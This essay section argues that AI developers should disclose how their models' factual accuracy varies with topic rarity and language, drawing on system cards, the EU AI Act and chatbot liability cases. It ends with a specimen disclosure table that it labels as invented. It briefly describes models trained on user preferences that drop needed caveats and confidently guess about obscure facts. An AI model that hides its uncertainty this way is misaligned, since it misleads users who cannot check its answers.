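The caution has some benefit, because unhedged answers are now more likely to be true. On the rare topic where 40% of the model's answers are true, 80% of its unhedged answers are true, up from 60%. But only 15% of its answers there are unhedged, and readers who have stopped noticing hedges won't notice which answers lack them.

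Many users would also rather not see hedges. In March 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant, then one of the models in ChatGPT, to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and said that the update directly reflected user feedback. Removing a caveat about the Lisbon earthquake is an improvement, and it makes the remaining caveats easier to notice. But users may dislike the caveat about the surveyor just as much. Someone who compares a plain "1821" with a reply that calls the year a guess will probably prefer the plain one, unless she has already checked the parish register. A model trained on such preferences may learn to leave out hedges on the topics where users can't tell that they need them.

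## What must developers disclose about uneven reliability?

Training on user preferences may remove the hedge from an answer about the surveyor, but the developer could still tell users that the model is weak on subjects like him. Whether it should is a separate question from whether the law requires it to, and the law currently requires much less disclosure than users need.

### The moral case

Finding out where a model fails takes its developer far less work than it takes its users. The genealogist would need nearly ten hours, at ten minutes per check, to do the 59 checks that would give her good evidence about the model's reliability on minor map-makers, and she would have to start again for village priests. If 10,000 genealogists did the same, they would spend about 98,000 hours learning something the developer could have measured once and published. The developer also has evidence that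 users can't get, such as the training text, the probabilities the model computes and other users' complaints.

Marchal and colleagues argue that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on what others know, and AI systems that supply some of this knowledge should have to demonstrate their competence in ways that others can verify. A good average score across topics doesn't demonstrate competence on obscure ones, such as little-known surveyors.

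Developers also invite people to rely on their models. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) compares companies' descriptions of their chatbots with their disclaimers. Microsoft described the new Bing as "like having a research assistant", while its disclaimer told users to double-check the facts before acting on them. A seller who knows that a car's brakes fade in the rain should tell the buyer, who can't find out by looking at the car. Developers should likewise disclose the topics on which they know a model is unreliable. A wrong birth year does less harm than a crash, but the genealogist can't tell from reading an answer that the model is unreliable on that topic.

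Testing how a model does on obscure surveyors isn't very expensive. Jung and Gonen's test with invented names, for example, needed no records to mark the answers. So a developer can't fairly excuse itself by saying it doesn't know how its model does on them because it has never tested this.

A few properties of a question predict much of the risk of error: how much people have written about the subject, which language the user writes in, and how recently the facts changed. A developer can disclose how these affect reliability instead of listing every topic. Similarly, many nautical charts divide the sea into zones by how well it has been surveyed, with a category for unassessed waters, so a captain can judge the risk without a list of the rocks that the chart has missed.

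Another objection is that any such description soon goes out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, ten weeks after the company published a system card (a report on how a new model was tested and what the tests found) for version 5.1. But developers already repeat dozens of tests for each release, and they could include this one. The figures will change more often than the general pattern that models do worse on obscure subjects. A version number and a date would show readers which model the figures describe. Unannounced updates are a harder problem, because users may not know that the model has changed.

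Hardly anyone reads the documentation. The card for version 5.1 has more than 200 pages, and the teenager who asks about the surveyor won't open it, so publishing a weakness there doesn't count as warning her. It does help people who can warn her, such as teachers, librarians, journalists and companies that build apps on the model. The maker of a genealogy app could show the error rate for obscure people beside the search box, but only if somebody has measured it.

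### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both released system cards in September 2026 with a section on factual errors. Neither section reports results by topic, rarity or language.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes testing the model on past ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. The two overall measures are whether the new model makes any error in its response and whether it repeats the reported one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor on both, especially at settings where it reasons very little before answering. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to errors, so the error rates will be much higher than in ordinary use.

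The choice of conversations creates a further problem that the warning doesn't cover, because users can report only the errors they notice. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors on common topics and 1,000 on rare ones, and users report 10% of the first group but only 0.5% of the second. The test set would contain 100 errors on common topics and 5 on rare ones. A developer could fix nearly all the reported errors without improving the model on rare topics such as surveyors.

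OpenAI's launch announcement for the same model also gave a single hallucination rate, which changed twice in about a day. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the rate was 4.2% in early versions of the page, 2% in a later one, and 4.2% again by the following evening. The previous model's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version and how the test is run, and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate.

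A variation of a few points matters little for a score of 80%, but it is as large as a 4.2% error rate itself. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details" about the hallucination test, not even the number of items. That number would help readers judge whether chance explains the change. With 500 items, chance leaves a margin of about 1.8 points either side of 4.2%. With 10,000, the margin is about 0.4 points, and a fall to 2% would need an explanation other than chance.

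The same model has a hallucination rate of 51% on AA-Omniscience. This is compatible with the 4.2% because the two figures measure different things, but a user who has seen only "4.2%" may think that about one answer in 25 is false, whatever the subject.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, uses the public part of AA-Omniscience, which makes its results easier to compare with those of other models. The model's net score was 0.57, or 57 on Artificial Analysis's scale. Anthropic also charts how many answers were correct, incorrect or abstentions, and explains that the new model abstains less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more correct and more incorrect answers.

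This is more useful than a net score alone, which can hide how often a model guesses. But the questions cover 41 topics, and the card combines the results for all of them. Since each question already has a topic label, a breakdown by topic would take Anthropic almost no work. A breakdown by rarity would take more, because somebody would have to estimate how much people have written about each subject.

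The card gives little information about how factual errors vary by language. It states that "output quality varies by language" and reports multilingual test scores among the model's capabilities, but its section on hallucinations doesn't compare languages. Anthropic disclosed more in its card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had separate sections on factual hallucinations in several languages and on questions with false premises. According to a summary of that card, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the language test covered 12 languages and drew on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of them. A test like that also comes close to measuring rarity, since a fact with an article in only one language is probably rare in the others.

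Developers can clearly describe a model's weakness at a particular task when they want to. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November card's finding that, in an exercise with expert teams, the model was very good at reviewing literature but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". Although the finding gives no error rate, a scientist who reads it knows to trust the model's summaries of past work more than its claims that an idea is new.

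A percentage improvement is less useful to users than an error rate, even when it is reported for particular fields. According to *Reading OpenAI's '52% Fewer Hallucinations' Claim*, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes questions in medicine, law and finance. That improvement could take an error rate from 40% to 19% or from 2% to just under 1%. A doctor could rely on a model with an error rate of about 1% for many purposes, but should check nearly everything from one with an error rate of 19%.

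Commercial pressure helps explain why developers prefer averages. If one company reports 38% accuracy on questions about obscure people and its rival reports 96% accuracy overall, the first company looks worse even if its model is better on every kind of question. A shared reporting format would remove this disadvantage. Outside testers can supply one, as Artificial Analysis partly does, but they don't have the developer's training text or its users' complaints.

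### Careless speech

Wachter and colleagues argue that the law should go beyond disclosure and require developers to make their models more truthful. They introduce the term "careless speech" for an answer that an average user would reasonably take as factual and that has at least one of several faults. The answer may be false, lack context, rely on a single viewpoint, cite references that don't support the claim, or give no sign of uncertainty where the training data contains few relevant sources. By this definition, answering "1821" without a caveat is careless speech even if the surveyor was born that year.

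In one of their examples, which closely resembles the surveyor's case, ChatGPT gave the wrong birthplace for one of the paper's lead authors, probably because the right one wasn't publicly available when OpenAI trained the model. In another, Bing explained why Boris Johnson had been indicted, though he never was, and cited a general news story about his and Donald Trump's troubles.

Wachter and colleagues worry more about subtle mistakes than glaring ones, because often only an expert would notice the subtle ones. Being misinformed by such a mistake is itself a harm to the listener. They also expect a slower harm to society as people repeat these mistakes and developers train later models on them. Shared knowledge would become less accurate and more uniform, with majority accounts crowding out minority ones. Existing law deals mainly with injuries to particular people, such as a ruined reputation,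 and has no good category for this harm to society.

They therefore propose a legal duty to minimise careless speech. It would bind providers of general-purpose language models and of commercial applications built on them. Providers would have to use open, democratic processes to bring their models closer to reliable sources and draw on a wider range of viewpoints.

They draw on existing duties in science and academia, education, and archives and libraries. They find that such duties in European law are few, often vague, and mostly confined to particular professions or public institutions. The precedent they consider most promising for private companies is a case in Germany's Federal Court of Justice about Google's autocomplete, which had linked a businessman's name with "Scientology" and "fraud". The court decided in 2013 that Google didn't have to check every suggestion in advance and could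 be liable only if it failed to act after learning of the violation.

That limit makes the precedent less useful on rare topics. The businessman noticed the suggestions and complained because they damaged his reputation. Nobody will complain about the surveyor's birth year, so a duty triggered by complaints would never apply to it. The paper also discusses a proposed EU directive on AI liability, but the European Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, but it compensates people for harms like injury and damaged property, not for a false date on a family tree.

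An obvious criticism of the proposed duty is that it is too broad. Almost any short answer leaves out some context, so a court would have to decide how much context is enough, and Wachter and colleagues accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether a given answer is careless. The duty could also endanger free speech, because a government that could punish untrue answers would gain influence over what counts as true. This risk is serious for disputed history but small for birth years. Setting general standards for developers through open, democratic processes might reduce the risk, but it could also turn a majority's view into the official one.

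The paper's account of the technology is also out of date. It says that language models have no internal conception of confidence and inevitably produce careless speech. But Steyvers and colleagues found that the probabilities models compute contain useful information about accuracy, and Gemini 4 Argon rarely guesses. This strengthens the case for a duty in one respect, since it is fairer to demand caution from developers who can provide it.

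A duty to publish error rates by kind of topic would be narrower and easier to defend. Officials would check whether the developer had run a proper test and reported it honestly, without having to settle any historical dispute. But a developer could comply even if its model kept making up birth years.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, passed in 2024, requires "high-risk" AI systems to be appropriately accurate. It also requires their instructions to state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe the system's limitations and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or assesses whether someone can repay a loan.

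These duties apply to companies that provide high-risk systems. The Act as passed set them to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. A general chatbot answering a question about a nineteenth-century surveyor is not a high-risk system, so Article 15 doesn't cover it.

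Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which have applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines in August 2026. A developer must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. The maker of the genealogy app is therefore entitled to some account of the model's limitations, but the genealogist isn't. The Act doesn't require that account to break down errors by topic.

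The developer must also publish a summary of what it trained the model on. This might show which websites and kinds of data it used, but it would be far too coarse to show whether they included the parish history. Chatbot providers must also make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious, but the genealogist already knows that. The Act does not require a developer to tell the public how often a general chatbot is wrong about obscure people.

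### When a warning becomes a defence

A warning can protect a developer as well as its users. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, Mark Walters, a radio host in the US state of Georgia, sued for defamation. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary falsely included an accusation that Walters had embezzled money. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial.

The court ruled against Walters partly because OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can be wrong. It thought a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. But the journalist also had more specific reasons for doubt. ChatGPT had told him during the conversation that it couldn't open the link he gave it, he had a copy of the real complaint, and he soon established that the accusation was false. The court also found that Walters had failed to prove fault or recoverable damages.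 The decision is therefore weak support for the claim that a notice under every answer excuses every error, and as a trial court's ruling it doesn't bind other courts.

A Canadian tribunal took a stricter view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, but it linked to a page on the airline's website with the correct policy, which didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read that page, and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was right and another wrong. The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts either.

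The correct page in Moffatt's case was much more specific than "AI can make mistakes", but it didn't protect the company, because nothing in the chatbot's answer gave him a reason to look at it. The journalist had good reasons for doubt, but the teenager who asks about the surveyor, like Moffatt, probably won't see a reason to check.

The worry that disclosure lets developers shift the blame is justified, particularly for general warnings, which place no burden on a company. A company could also defend itself with a specific disclosure by saying that it had warned people about obscure subjects. But the disclosure would also be evidence that the company knew about the problem. A developer that admitted its model was usually wrong about obscure people would soon have to explain why the model answers such questions so readily. That pressure is a good reason to want companies to publish such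 figures, and it may be one reason they don't.

Disclosing a model's uneven reliability does not morally excuse the developer from its other duties. The developer still has to reduce errors where it can, and to have the model hedge or abstain on topics where errors persist.

### What a usable disclosure would contain

Users need to know which part of a disclosure applies to their question before they see the answer. The disclosure should therefore group questions by something users can look up, such as whether the subject has an encyclopedia article. The developer should choose these groups before testing the system, so that it can't define them to fit the questions the system got right.

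For each group of questions, the developer should report how often the model answers and how many of those answers are true. If it reported only the second figure, a model that answered three easy questions correctly and declined the rest would look excellent. The developer should also disclose the number of questions, the model version, and whether the model could search the web. An outside tester should keep some of the questions private, since the developer could otherwise train its model on them.

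The specimen below is an illustration. The model and all its figures are invented.

> *Specimen disclosure: Example Model 3, version of 2 November 2026*
>
> We asked 2,000 questions in each group, without web search and in English unless stated. An outside tester wrote half the questions and checked our marking.

| Subject of the question | Questions answered | Answers that were true |
|---|---|---|
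| Has a long encyclopedia article | 97% | 98% |
| Has only a short article | 80% | 81% |
| Has no article | 45% | 38% |
| Has a long article, question in Portuguese | 93% | 90% |
| Does not exist | 20% | None |

> In every group, answers about birth dates and family members were less accurate than the rest. The model's answers often sound equally confident in all groups. If your subject has no encyclopedia article, the answer is best treated as a lead to check. We repeat this test for every new version and keep the old results online.

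The surveyor has no encyclopedia article, so the genealogist would look at the third row. The 38% there comes from about 900 answers, so its margin of error is roughly three points either way. But that figure covers all kinds of questions, and hers is about a birth date, so she should expect the model's answer to be somewhat less reliable than the figure suggests.
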